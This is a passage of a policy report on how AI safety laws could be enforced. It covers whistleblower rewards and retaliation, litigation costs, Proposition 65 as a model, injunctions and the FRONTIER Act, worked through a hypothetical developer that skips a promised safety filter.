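Cases with whistleblowers end in heavier penalties. Call, Martin and colleagues (*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, 2018) studied SEC and Justice Department actions over false financial reports. The trade publication CFO reported that their data covered 658 investigations, 22.5% with a whistleblower. The government was 8.5% more likely to impose a financial penalty on the company when a whistleblower took part. The predicted average penalty was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one, and the average prison sentence was 41.9 months with a whistleblower, compared with 22.5 months without one.

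These figures don't show that the whistleblowers caused the heavier penalties. An employee is more likely to risk her job over a huge fraud than a small one, and a huge fraud would bring a large penalty anyway. Kuvvet (2019), in *Are a few huge outcomes distorting financial misconduct research?*, compared this to medical emergencies, where the worst cases lead to both more emergency calls and more treatment, but the calls don't make the patients sicker.

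Call and colleagues tried to address this by adjusting for the seriousness of the misconduct, the harm done and the company's cooperation, among other things. But they could adjust only for what they could measure. They also urged caution about the sizes of the penalties and sentences because a few cases were extreme. Kuvvet went further, arguing that the 11 largest outcomes among 1,133 enforcement actions drove the results. In *A Response to "Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?"*, Call, Sharp and Wilde (2019) denied that the findings depended solely on extreme cases.

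Dey and colleagues have better evidence of cause and effect, but they studied a different question, which is what happens when whistleblowers can expect more money. Between 1994 and 2007, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that made qui tam suits more rewarding in their regions. One ruling let whistleblowers recover more than the damages alleged in their original complaint. Using 5,138 suits, the researchers compared the trial courts bound by each ruling with other courts, before and after it. The rulings should not have affected what employees knew about fraud, so a change only in the courts bound by them probably came from the larger rewards.

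The number of suits rose by 6.9%. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in settlement each rose by about 3%. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

One of the three rulings stopped the department from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined, which gave officials a reason to join more cases even if the evidence was no better. The evidence that rewards increased the number of suits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved the quality of suits.

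### What happens to people who come forward

In Dyck and colleagues' sample, about 40% of employee whistleblowers hid their identities. Of those named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 relators, 22 of them insiders, from cases that drug companies had settled, for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. Sixteen of the insiders learned of the misconduct through a new job or a promotion. Eighteen first tried to fix the problem inside the company, and 18 described pressure from the company after they complained. One said a company lawyer had offered money to drop the suit. Thirteen relators had stress-related health problems, and at least eight insiders described devastating financial losses. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked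 in the drug industry afterward.

These relators were successful, but their cases took nearly five years on average. The median payment was $3 million after taxes and lawyers' fees, yet most of them thought their payment was too little for the time they spent and the damage to their careers. Relators who lose presumably fare worse.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample and found less bleak results. More than a third of employee relators said they had been fired, while 21% reported no retaliation. The researchers used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies. The whistleblowers' long-term income was about 8.6% lower, or $6,500 a year, but they had no more divorces or bankruptcies than those colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000.

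That comparison probably misses some of the harm. The researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighborhood, so someone who lost a good job but kept their house would appear to have lost nothing. The expected reward is also an average, and fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement. AI engineers would fare worse because they earn more. Someone earning $500,000 a year would lose $43,000 a year at the 8.6% rate, so $140,000 would cover a little over three years of losses.

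### Whistleblower rights at AI companies

Under SB 53, only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue over retaliation. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and any danger they report must be specific and substantial. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

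If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have done the same anyway. But the act might not cover a contractor, or an engineer who works on something else and happens to discover a missing filter. They would then have to rely on more general laws.

Departing staff may have given up more rights than they realize. In 2024 OpenAI employees revealed exit agreements under which people could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the promise. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't give them a general right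 to criticize their employer in public.

The SEC has a similar rule for securities violations and enforces it without requiring proof that an agreement silenced anyone. In one group of cases, companies paid penalties of $19,500 to $1.39 million over the wording of employment and severance agreements, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. The SEC had not found that any of the companies enforced the terms.

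No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, let them complain to the Labor Department and then sue, and provide for reinstatement and double back pay.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would treat any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Employees would often be the first to know about such an incident. A discussion draft included whistleblower protections, but the bill introduced in July appears to omit them.

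### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the three had done.

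The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

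Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A retaliation suit could force OpenAI to produce them, but SB 53 might not help the three researchers. The act doesn't protect employees for reporting to an outside evaluator, even one the developer invited in. They would have to show that they had also raised a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act with a manager or an official, and that this contributed to their dismissal. None of them appears to have sued.

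The firings could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, whatever the reason for them. Those employees would know that three colleagues had lost their jobs, but not what information they had allegedly mishandled. A legislature could reduce that uncertainty by adding approved evaluators and auditors to the protected list and setting rules on what employees may share with them.

### Rewards or protections?

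The evidence that rewards bring insiders forward is stronger than the evidence that job protections do. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protections for employees who report fraud at public companies. Dyck and colleagues' data, which end in 2004, show no sign of the increase in reporting that Congress wanted. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% after the act. This doesn't prove that the protections failed, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% at the same time, so the employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them came forward.

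All 26 relators Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said that money had not motivated them, and only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they acted for money. A reward may also matter mostly because it persuades a lawyer to take the case, or because it lets the employee afford to do what they already thought was right.

California protects AI employees who report safety problems but doesn't reward them. The SEC's program could reward some of them if a developer lied to investors about safety. It pays 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions, so an informant would receive $5 million to $15 million if a $50 million penalty were collected. The largest award as of May 2023 was nearly $279 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Issues Record $279 Million Award to Whistleblower Expanding an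 Existing Investigation*. Most informants get nothing, though. Call and colleagues noted that only 34 people had received awards in the program's first five years.

The SEC program would not help an employee whose company openly took a dangerous risk without misleading anyone. Rewards also arrive years after the employee has lost her salary. Kesselheim and colleagues suggested supporting relators financially while their cases continue. For AI, this support might do more than a large reward at the end, particularly when the aim is to stop a release and there may be no money to share.

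### False and premature reports

Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to say. The SEC received an average of 49 whistleblower tips per working day in 2021, according to *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Someone has to read enough of each tip to decide whether to investigate, and a small state office could not handle nearly that many.

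Outsiders can't easily judge how well the SEC chooses. When it pays an award, it doesn't reveal the company or the informant's connection to it, according to *Going Darker*. An analysis in ProMarket of about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025 raised the concern that the program mostly finds the violations that are easiest to detect. A similar program for AI, if run by officials with little technical knowledge, could likewise pursue late paperwork and overlook a badly designed safety test.

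The worry that rewards produce mainly baseless claims has less support. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of securities suits were frivolous in health care, where rewards are common, than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards increased, the share of relators who had first complained inside the company did not drop.

In AI, an honest but premature report may be a bigger problem than a dishonest one. An engineer who sees a filter fail a test may not know that another team has installed a second filter that blocks the same requests. If she tells the attorney general, officials can check with the company and drop the matter within days. If she tells the press, the company may delay releasing a safe model, and attackers may learn from the story where to look for weaknesses. SB 53 protects her only if she tells the attorney general, which limits the damage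 from mistakes. But if she is right and the attorney general does nothing, she has no protected way to go public.

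## What litigation costs, who pays and how long it takes

A plaintiff with standing and a cause of action still has to decide whether the case is worth its cost. Economists describe that decision with a short formula. She sues if

*p* × (*S* + *F*) > *C*

Here *p* is her chance of winning, *S* is the share of the recovery she would keep, *F* is the legal fees the defendant would have to repay her, and *C* is what the case costs her. In a citizen suit *S* is zero, because the government receives the penalties.

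Suppose an advocacy group would have to spend $400,000 to sue the developer that released its model without the promised filter, and has a 70% chance of winning. If the court would make the developer repay the full cost, the group would get back $280,000 on average, so it would lose money on average despite having a strong case. If it could also keep a quarter of a $1 million penalty, its average return would rise to $455,000, which is more than the suit would cost.

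American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, win or lose, so *F* depends on a statute. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the Supreme Court held that judges in Clean Water Act cases can't increase a fee award to compensate lawyers for the risk of losing, though California judges can. With the same 70% chance, a California award of 1.5 times the group's costs would be worth $420,000 on average, just enough to justify suing.

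Federal and California courts also differ on whether a defendant who gives in early owes the plaintiff's legal fees. In *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff generally hasn't "prevailed" if the defendant changes its conduct without a court order. California's supreme court took the opposite view in *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004). In that case, the carmaker had offered refunds on a pickup truck after overstating how much it could tow. A developer that published its missing framework a week after being sued might owe fees in California but not in federal court.

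### Too many suits or too few

Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, compared a plaintiff's incentive to sue with what would be best for society. A plaintiff considers her own legal costs but not the defendant's, which tends to produce too many suits. She also ignores the benefit to others when the threat of suits makes companies more careful, which tends to produce too few. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, extended the argument to decisions about whether to settle and how much to spend on a trial.

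Both errors could occur in suits against AI developers. Suppose a developer publishes a required summary one day late, which hurts nobody. A plaintiff spends $50,000 on a case she is sure to win, the company spends $200,000 defending it, and she collects a $100,000 reward. She gains $50,000, but the two sides have spent $250,000 on a harmless breach. A different suit might remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster killing a million people, but a resident who had to pay for it and could collect nothing would have no financial reason to file.

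Raising *S* and *F* for every breach would encourage both suits. A legislature that wanted to encourage only the second would have to make the reward depend on how serious the breach was.

### What cases have cost

Most civil cases cost less than people expect. Lee and Willging's 2009 survey for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, covered cases where the parties had exchanged evidence. The median cost was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. For each side, costs reached roughly $300,000 or more in only about one case in twenty.

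A suit against a frontier developer would probably be expensive. The New York Times Company, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024. A dispute about one missing filter should cost much less, because the Times case involves enormous amounts of training data. But few advocacy groups could afford even a tenth of what the Times spent.

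Much of a large company's litigation costs come from finding and reading its own documents. In a 2012 RAND study, Pace and Zakaras examined 57 cases at eight large companies and found a median cost of $1.8 million for producing electronic records. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on reviewing the documents, which AI can now do much more cheaply.

Most available data on fees in environmental suits come from cases against the government. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that the Treasury had paid about $1.8 million a year to successful plaintiffs in suits against the EPA. The Justice Department spent at least $3.3 million a year defending those suits, or roughly $21,000 for each new one. That figure is low because many cases were about missed deadlines or could be decided on the agency's existing records. California's suit against OpenAI will cost far more because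 it involves subpoenas and technical evidence.

In securities class actions, investors pay their lawyers out of the settlement. *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (Flores, Starykh and Velikova) puts plaintiffs' legal fees and expenses at $797 million in 2025, about 27% of the $2.9 billion in settlements. Lawyers receive nothing from the cases they lose, so the fees from successful cases have to cover the cost of the lost ones.

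When a European consumer organization sues for compensation under the Representative Actions Directive, the loser generally pays the winner's costs, so the organization has to budget for the developer's lawyers as well as its own.

### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 is the closest existing model for private enforcement of AI disclosure duties. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A private enforcer can sue without having been injured, can recover legal fees and keeps 25% of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 per violation. Once the enforcer has shown an exposure, the business has to prove that the exposure was too small to need a warning.

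Before suing, a private enforcer must also certify that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence and thinks the case has merit. About 40 private enforcers still sent 5,398 notices in 2024, up from 4,142 the year before, according to the National Law Review. That is ten times as many as citizens sent each year under all the federal environmental laws in May's count.

The table uses the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* and the office's figures for 2014, 2015 and 2017. It leaves out the rest of the money, which companies paid in place of penalties.

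| Year | Settlements | Total paid | Lawyers' fees and costs | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 663 | $29.5 million | 71% | 17% |
| 2015 | 582 | $26.2 million | 68% | 19% |
| 2017 | 688 | $25.8 million | 76% | 19% |
| 2018 | 829 | $35.2 million | 77.5% | 17% |

The official summaries stop at 2019. In *Proposition 65* (2025), CalChamber, a business lobby that wants the law changed, cites state data showing more than 1,300 settlements totaling $101 million in 2024.

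The average settlement in 2018 was about $42,000, of which lawyers received $33,000. The average penalty was about $7,300, and the enforcer's quarter of that was around $1,800. The fees make the suits worthwhile, since the bounty is tiny, although critics call these plaintiffs "bounty hunters". Lawyers received 93% of the money from the 125 settlements that one enforcer, Ecological Alliance, reached that year, and 55% of the money from the Environmental Research Center's 47.

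A high share for lawyers doesn't prove abuse, since these suits are supposed to produce warnings or safer products, not compensation. Fees can also make up a large share of the payment in the attorney general's own cases. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026) reports that the company Jayone agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees in a recent settlement over lead and cadmium in seafood.

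Cases in which the public gets nothing are more troubling. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a reform bill, describes a 2024 settlement with Bumble Bee Foods that let mercury exposure increase without requiring a warning. The court approved it over the attorney general's objection. In another case, a judge approved warnings about propane tanks that the attorney general said would never reach consumers.

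AB 2577 became law on September 27, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). The version that the Assembly analyzed in March required a settlement over a missing warning to provide the warning or reduce the exposure. It also let judges approve a settlement while reconsidering the lawyers' fees, whereas previously they could only accept or reject the whole deal.

### Did Proposition 65 change products?

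Researchers at Silent Spring Institute, a non-profit that studies chemicals and health, and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% said the law had led businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 63% said it also affected products sold outside California. Companies were very reluctant to put a cancer warning on a label, and removing the chemical avoided both the label and the lawsuit.

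Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies are less conclusive. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) tracked 37 chemicals in national blood and urine samples. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not California had listed the chemical, so the declines are hard to attribute to Proposition 65. Median levels of bisphenol A, used in plastics, fell 15% after California listed it. Levels of its unlisted relative bisphenol S rose 20% over the same period, apparently because manufacturers had replaced bisphenol A with it.

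California later listed bisphenol S under Proposition 65 too. The chemical accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, and two enforcers sued hundreds of companies over it, mostly because of receipt paper and labels (LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026)).

Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, argue that counting lawsuits misses much of Proposition 65's benefit. They credit the law partly for limits on toxic metals in jewelry and on phthalates, a group of plastic softeners. They call their article "intentionally lopsided" because it doesn't weigh the law's costs, and Polsky used to bring Proposition 65 cases for the state. But their evidence fits the interviews. The law seems to have mainly influenced manufacturers who wanted to avoid an embarrassing label. It seems to have had much less effect on shoppers, who see so many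 warnings that they may ignore them.

An AI developer would probably also dislike having to announce that it had skipped a safety test. It might respond as the plastics manufacturers did, by passing the test its framework names but leaving a similar danger untested. The small, quick settlements should be less of a problem, because OpenAI can afford to fight a weak claim, whereas a shop will pay $42,000 to avoid a trial.

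Other private enforcement laws pose a greater danger to AI companies. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, argue against private suits over AI and point to the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows damages of up to $1,500 per call or text. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. Similar damages for every user of a model could bankrupt a developer over a minor breach.

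Compulsory warnings can also conflict with the First Amendment. A federal court ruled in 2025 that California could not require cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagree about the risk (LexBlog). The state appealed. A law that made developers warn of catastrophe could be challenged on the same ground, but whether a company ran a particular test is a matter of fact.

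### How long cases take

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, about one model every nine weeks. Few lawsuits finish in that time. The table mixes averages with single cases, so its figures are only a rough guide.

| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| A Proposition 65 claim over lead, from notice to settlement | Under 4 months |
| *Hunt v. OpenAI*, from filing to first dismissal | About 4 months |
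| *Musk v. OpenAI*, from filing to judgment | 21 months |
| Securities class actions settled in 2025, median | 3.5 years |
| Qui tam suits against drug companies, average | Nearly 5 years |
| Clean Air Act suit against ExxonMobil, from filing to the appeals court's final ruling | 14 years |

The securities figure comes from Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements*. If OpenAI kept releasing models at its 2025 pace, it would release about 20 more before a typical securities class action settled. The case in the first row settled quickly, but that didn't end the matter because the judge refused to approve the lawyers' fees. The attorney general had pointed out that the same lawyers had already collected at least $7.08 million from similar lead cases (LexBlog).

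A slow case can still deter future breaches, but it can't stop a release. If the company has published the model's weights, no later court order can get them back.

### Preliminary injunctions

The only remedy that can arrive in time is a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. In an emergency, a federal judge can first issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days. Rulings on preliminary injunctions can still be slow. A judge refused to suspend California's training data law about nine weeks after xAI sued, and Florida has waited more than two months for a ruling on its motion against OpenAI.

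The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether Navy sonar was harming whales off California. A plaintiff must show that:

- she will probably win the case
- she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favors her
- the order is in the public interest

The Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, and it sided with the Navy largely because the Navy's training was important. A developer that supplies the military would rely heavily on that reasoning.

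The second requirement, that irreparable harm be probable, is the hardest for AI plaintiffs to meet. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is not probable. A business that paid for a model with a filter has a much better claim to standing, but its loss is financial, and damages can repair it. The plaintiff most likely to meet the requirement may be a company like Hugging Face, if it could show that the same tests were continuing.

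California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so they can give more weight to a small risk of a terrible outcome. A California order that requires a company to do something is normally suspended while the company appeals, but an order that forbids something stays in force. A plaintiff who sued before the release could ask the judge to forbid it. One who sued afterward might have to ask the judge to make the company install the filter, and could wait a year or more for the appeal.

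Private plaintiffs usually also have to guarantee that they will cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a delay would cost the developer $100 million a month, a full guarantee for three months would be $300 million. Federal judges often ask public-interest groups for only a token amount, but don't have to. California law exempts the state from this requirement.

All of this assumes the plaintiff knows about the release beforehand. Outsiders usually hear of a new model on the day it comes out, so a suit to prevent a release would almost always depend on an insider.

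### Costs particular to AI cases

Someone has to explain to a judge why a test was inadequate, and many of the people best qualified to do it work for the developers, own shares in them or have signed confidentiality agreements with them. An independent expert may also need access to the model and enough computing power to repeat the test.

Courts normally protect trade secrets with an order that limits who can see the evidence, sometimes to outside lawyers and experts only. An advocacy group might then have to decide whether to settle without seeing the documents its lawyers consider decisive. These restrictions also add work. In the New York Times case, the newspapers' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on machines the company controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some of the results. OpenAI blamed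 a change the newspapers had requested.

Some confidential evidence would also be dangerous if it leaked. If the dispute is over whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, the most useful exhibit may be the model's answers. Sealed documents are only as secure as the court's computers. After an apparent breach of their filing system came to light in January 2021, federal courts began accepting their most sensitive documents only on paper or on secure devices. An AI case might need the same precautions, plus experts with security clearances. If the government had classified the answers, it could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out of a civil case altogether.

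### Would lawsuits make safety documents less candid?

Developers can argue that the threat of suits would discourage employees from writing honestly about risk. If an engineer writes "this filter fails one time in ten", plaintiffs could use it as evidence. The company's lawyers may tell her to report such problems by phone instead, and may reduce the company's safety framework to commitments it cannot fail to meet. The four non-profits suing in San Francisco have already used Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger against Anthropic, which gives other executives a reason to keep theirs private.

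American law already addresses this worry in other areas. It bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits so that investigators can write freely. A federal rule of evidence generally stops a plaintiff from proving negligence by showing that the company fixed the problem afterward.

The evidence that the threat of lawsuits discourages candor is weaker than one might expect. Houston, Lin and colleagues found that companies published more earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit rose. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits, according to a 2010 study by Kachalia and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not have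 caused the drop, but it evidently didn't cause a surge in suits.

The risk also depends on what the developer is liable for. An honest memo about a model's dangers helps the plaintiff if the developer is liable for releasing a dangerous model. If the developer is instead liable for skipping a test it promised, a candid record of the test is its best defense, although this kind of liability would still give it a reason to promise less testing.

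## One breach of a safety framework under each enforcement rule

This section applies each rule to the same breach, the invented case of the model released without its promised bioweapon filter. The developer promised the filter in its safety framework but doesn't mention it in the report it publishes with the model. One engineer, who was supposed to arrange outside testing of the filter, knows the testing never happened. The breach harms nobody, and the maximum penalty is $1 million.

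### Only the attorney general can sue

Because the engineer's job concerns catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 gives her some job protection, but nothing else, if she reports the breach to the attorney general. The office can then subpoena the contract for the outside testing, and if there isn't one, it has most of the evidence it needs. A court can fine the company up to $1 million. If the attorney general also sues under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the court can order the company to install the filter.

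The main danger is that the office does nothing, because nobody can appeal that choice. If the engineer doesn't report the breach, the office may never learn of it, although the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 might uncover it.

### Any citizen can sue

If California added a citizen suit to SB 53, an advocacy group could sue, but it would first have to find out about the missing filter. The act doesn't protect an engineer who tells an advocacy group. Unless the legislature extended the act's whistleblower protections to that engineer, most suits would probably depend on leaks.

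After 60 days' notice, the group could ask a state judge to impose a penalty, paid to the state, and to order the company to install the filter. The company would probably install it before the 60 days ran out. The group would then have achieved its main aim without filing a case, but nobody would repay its legal fees. The group could still sue for the penalty if the law covered past violations. In federal court, it would also need a member with an injury.

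### The engineer sues for the state

The federal False Claims Act wouldn't apply unless the developer had sold the model to the government. But if California let private people sue for SB 53's penalty on similar terms, the engineer could file under seal without waiting for anyone else to act. If the attorney general joined the case and won the full penalty, the engineer would receive $150,000 to $250,000. If the engineer won the full penalty alone, she would receive $250,000 to $300,000.

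The model would stay on sale during the sealed investigation unless the judge could order an early fix. The attorney general could ask the judge to dismiss the case. The engineer might decide that the reward wasn't worth her career, and nobody else would know enough to sue.

### An advocacy group sues over its own costs

An advocacy group could try this today by bringing a UCL claim based on the breach of SB 53, relying on the *Aetna* decision, which treats diverted staff time as a loss. If the breach is secret, the group can't yet have spent staff time responding to it. It would have to learn of the missing filter and spend staff time on something other than a lawsuit, such as advising hospitals that use the model, before suing.

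The judge could order the developer to install the filter but could not award the group a penalty. The developer would argue that the group had only done its usual advocacy, and that the legislature wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer.

### A shareholder sues

Shareholders can sue for fraud only if a false statement cost them money, and news of a harmless breach might not move the share price. They could instead accuse the directors of poor oversight. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect company records if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which the engineer's account might provide. But a 2025 amendment mostly limits these inspections to formal documents such as board minutes.

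Board minutes that never mentioned model safety would help the plaintiffs, as similar gaps did in the Blue Bell case. One missed test at a company with a safety committee would be much weaker evidence. Any damages would go to the company. A settlement might add a safety expert to the board, but that would be an indirect way to get a filter installed.

### Which plaintiffs could afford to sue

The plaintiff's decision formula, *p* × (*S* + *F*) > *C*, gives a rough idea of who would bring the case. The table below relies on these assumptions:

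- Every case costs $400,000, and private plaintiffs who win get that back from the developer.
- The judge imposes the full $1 million penalty where the law allows one.
- With the engineer's help, a plaintiff has a 70% chance of proving the breach.
- The advocacy group suing over its own costs has only an even chance of establishing standing, so its overall chance is 35%.
- The shareholder has a 10% chance. She owns $2 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion, so if the directors repaid the company's $1 million fine, her part would be worth about $1.33.
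- The engineer wins without the attorney general and receives 30% of the penalty. If she loses $43,000 a year in pay for five years, her costs rise by $215,000.

| Plaintiff | Chance of winning (*p*) | Share kept (*S*) | Fees repaid (*F*) | Cost (*C*) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | 70% | $1 million, for the state | $0 | $400,000 | +$300,000 |
| Group bringing a citizen suit | 70% | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | −$120,000 |
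| Engineer, ignoring lost pay | 70% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | +$90,000 |
| Engineer, counting lost pay | 70% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $615,000 | −$125,000 |
| Group suing over its own costs | 35% | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | −$260,000 |
| Shareholder | 10% | $1.33 | $400,000 | $400,000 | −$360,000 |

The percentages are guesses, but a plaintiff who can recover only her costs will lose money on average at any chance of winning below 100%. With a 70% chance of winning, the group bringing a citizen suit would need about 17% of the penalty as well as its costs to break even. The engineer would need a penalty of about $1.6 million to make up for her lost pay.

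Money isn't the only motive. A donor might gladly pay $120,000 for a working filter. The attorney general's figure overstates the office's incentive, because the money goes to the state and the office gives up time it could have spent on another case.

If the engineer said nothing and everyone's chance of proving the breach fell to 20%, even the attorney general would lose $200,000 on average by suing. But the office could send a subpoena, which would cost far less than a lawsuit, before deciding whether to sue.

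### Model bills that apply after harm

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model state bills that would help injured people sue, but neither would let anyone sue over this breach.

The first bill would make a frontier developer liable for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published in July, lists "a private right of action (including class actions)" and civil penalties that the attorney general could seek. The bill would also bar developers from forcing victims into arbitration. But it would apply only after at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

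The second, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a frontier model as a product under a state's existing liability law. A court deciding whether the model was defective would have to consider how well the developer had tested it. The developer would have to keep its test records for at least six years, and if it couldn't produce them, the court "may draw an adverse inference against the developer". The missing test would therefore be powerful evidence if someone later used the model to make a weapon. The developer might run the test to avoid this, but only if it thought a disaster was likely enough to worry about.

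### Officials only, or certified developers

Goldberg and Hansen, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, would leave a harmless breach entirely to officials. They argue that private litigation should be limited to compensating people who have been injured, and that setting a fine "requires prosecutorial judgment, not a for-profit motive". One of their examples is a woman who filed more than 600 disability-access suits over hotel websites in five years, though she had no plans to stay at the hotels.

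Their objection is strongest against letting lawyers keep the penalties, which a citizen suit doesn't allow. They also say investigators need discretion because an AI error may be the fault of the developer, a business using the model or the user. That matters less here because only the developer promised the filter.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who briefly advised the Trump White House, proposed in 2025 that the government instead license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from damages suits over their customers' misuse of models. Losing that protection could cost a developer far more than $1 million, so the certifier would have leverage to make the developer add the missing filter. But the public would have to trust the certifier to use that leverage, and certifiers would be competing for developers' business.

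OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It has since moved toward supporting regulation. In September 2026 Sam Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

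In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft bill that would set a federal standard and replace state laws on catastrophic AI risk. It would let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over harm from defective design or a failure to warn. Like the institute's model bills, it is mainly about compensation for harm, so it would probably not help anyone challenge the missing filter.

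### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would make the breach illegal under federal law. It would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The penalty is "not more than $1,000,000 per violation", and each day counts as a separate violation, so leaving the filter out for 60 days could cost up to $60 million. Officials could also seek "an injunction ensuring compliance", a remedy that isn't in SB 53's penalty clause.

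Only the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who had opted in to the bill's reporting system, could sue. A federal suit would block new state suits over the same breach and pause existing ones. The Clean Water Act lets officials block a citizen suit only if they prosecute diligently, but this bill has no such condition. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could sue it and settle for a token amount. A state could resume its case only if the federal one ended "without a binding resolution on the merits", and a settlement approved by a judge might count as a binding resolution.

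The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for instance until the developer installed a filter. A developer could go to court if the government restricted its model on that ground without following the bill's procedure. The bill doesn't give residents a right to sue if the Secretary fails to act. It lets people sue the licensed organizations that would assess the largest developers, but only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

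### What federal preemption would leave

Under the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

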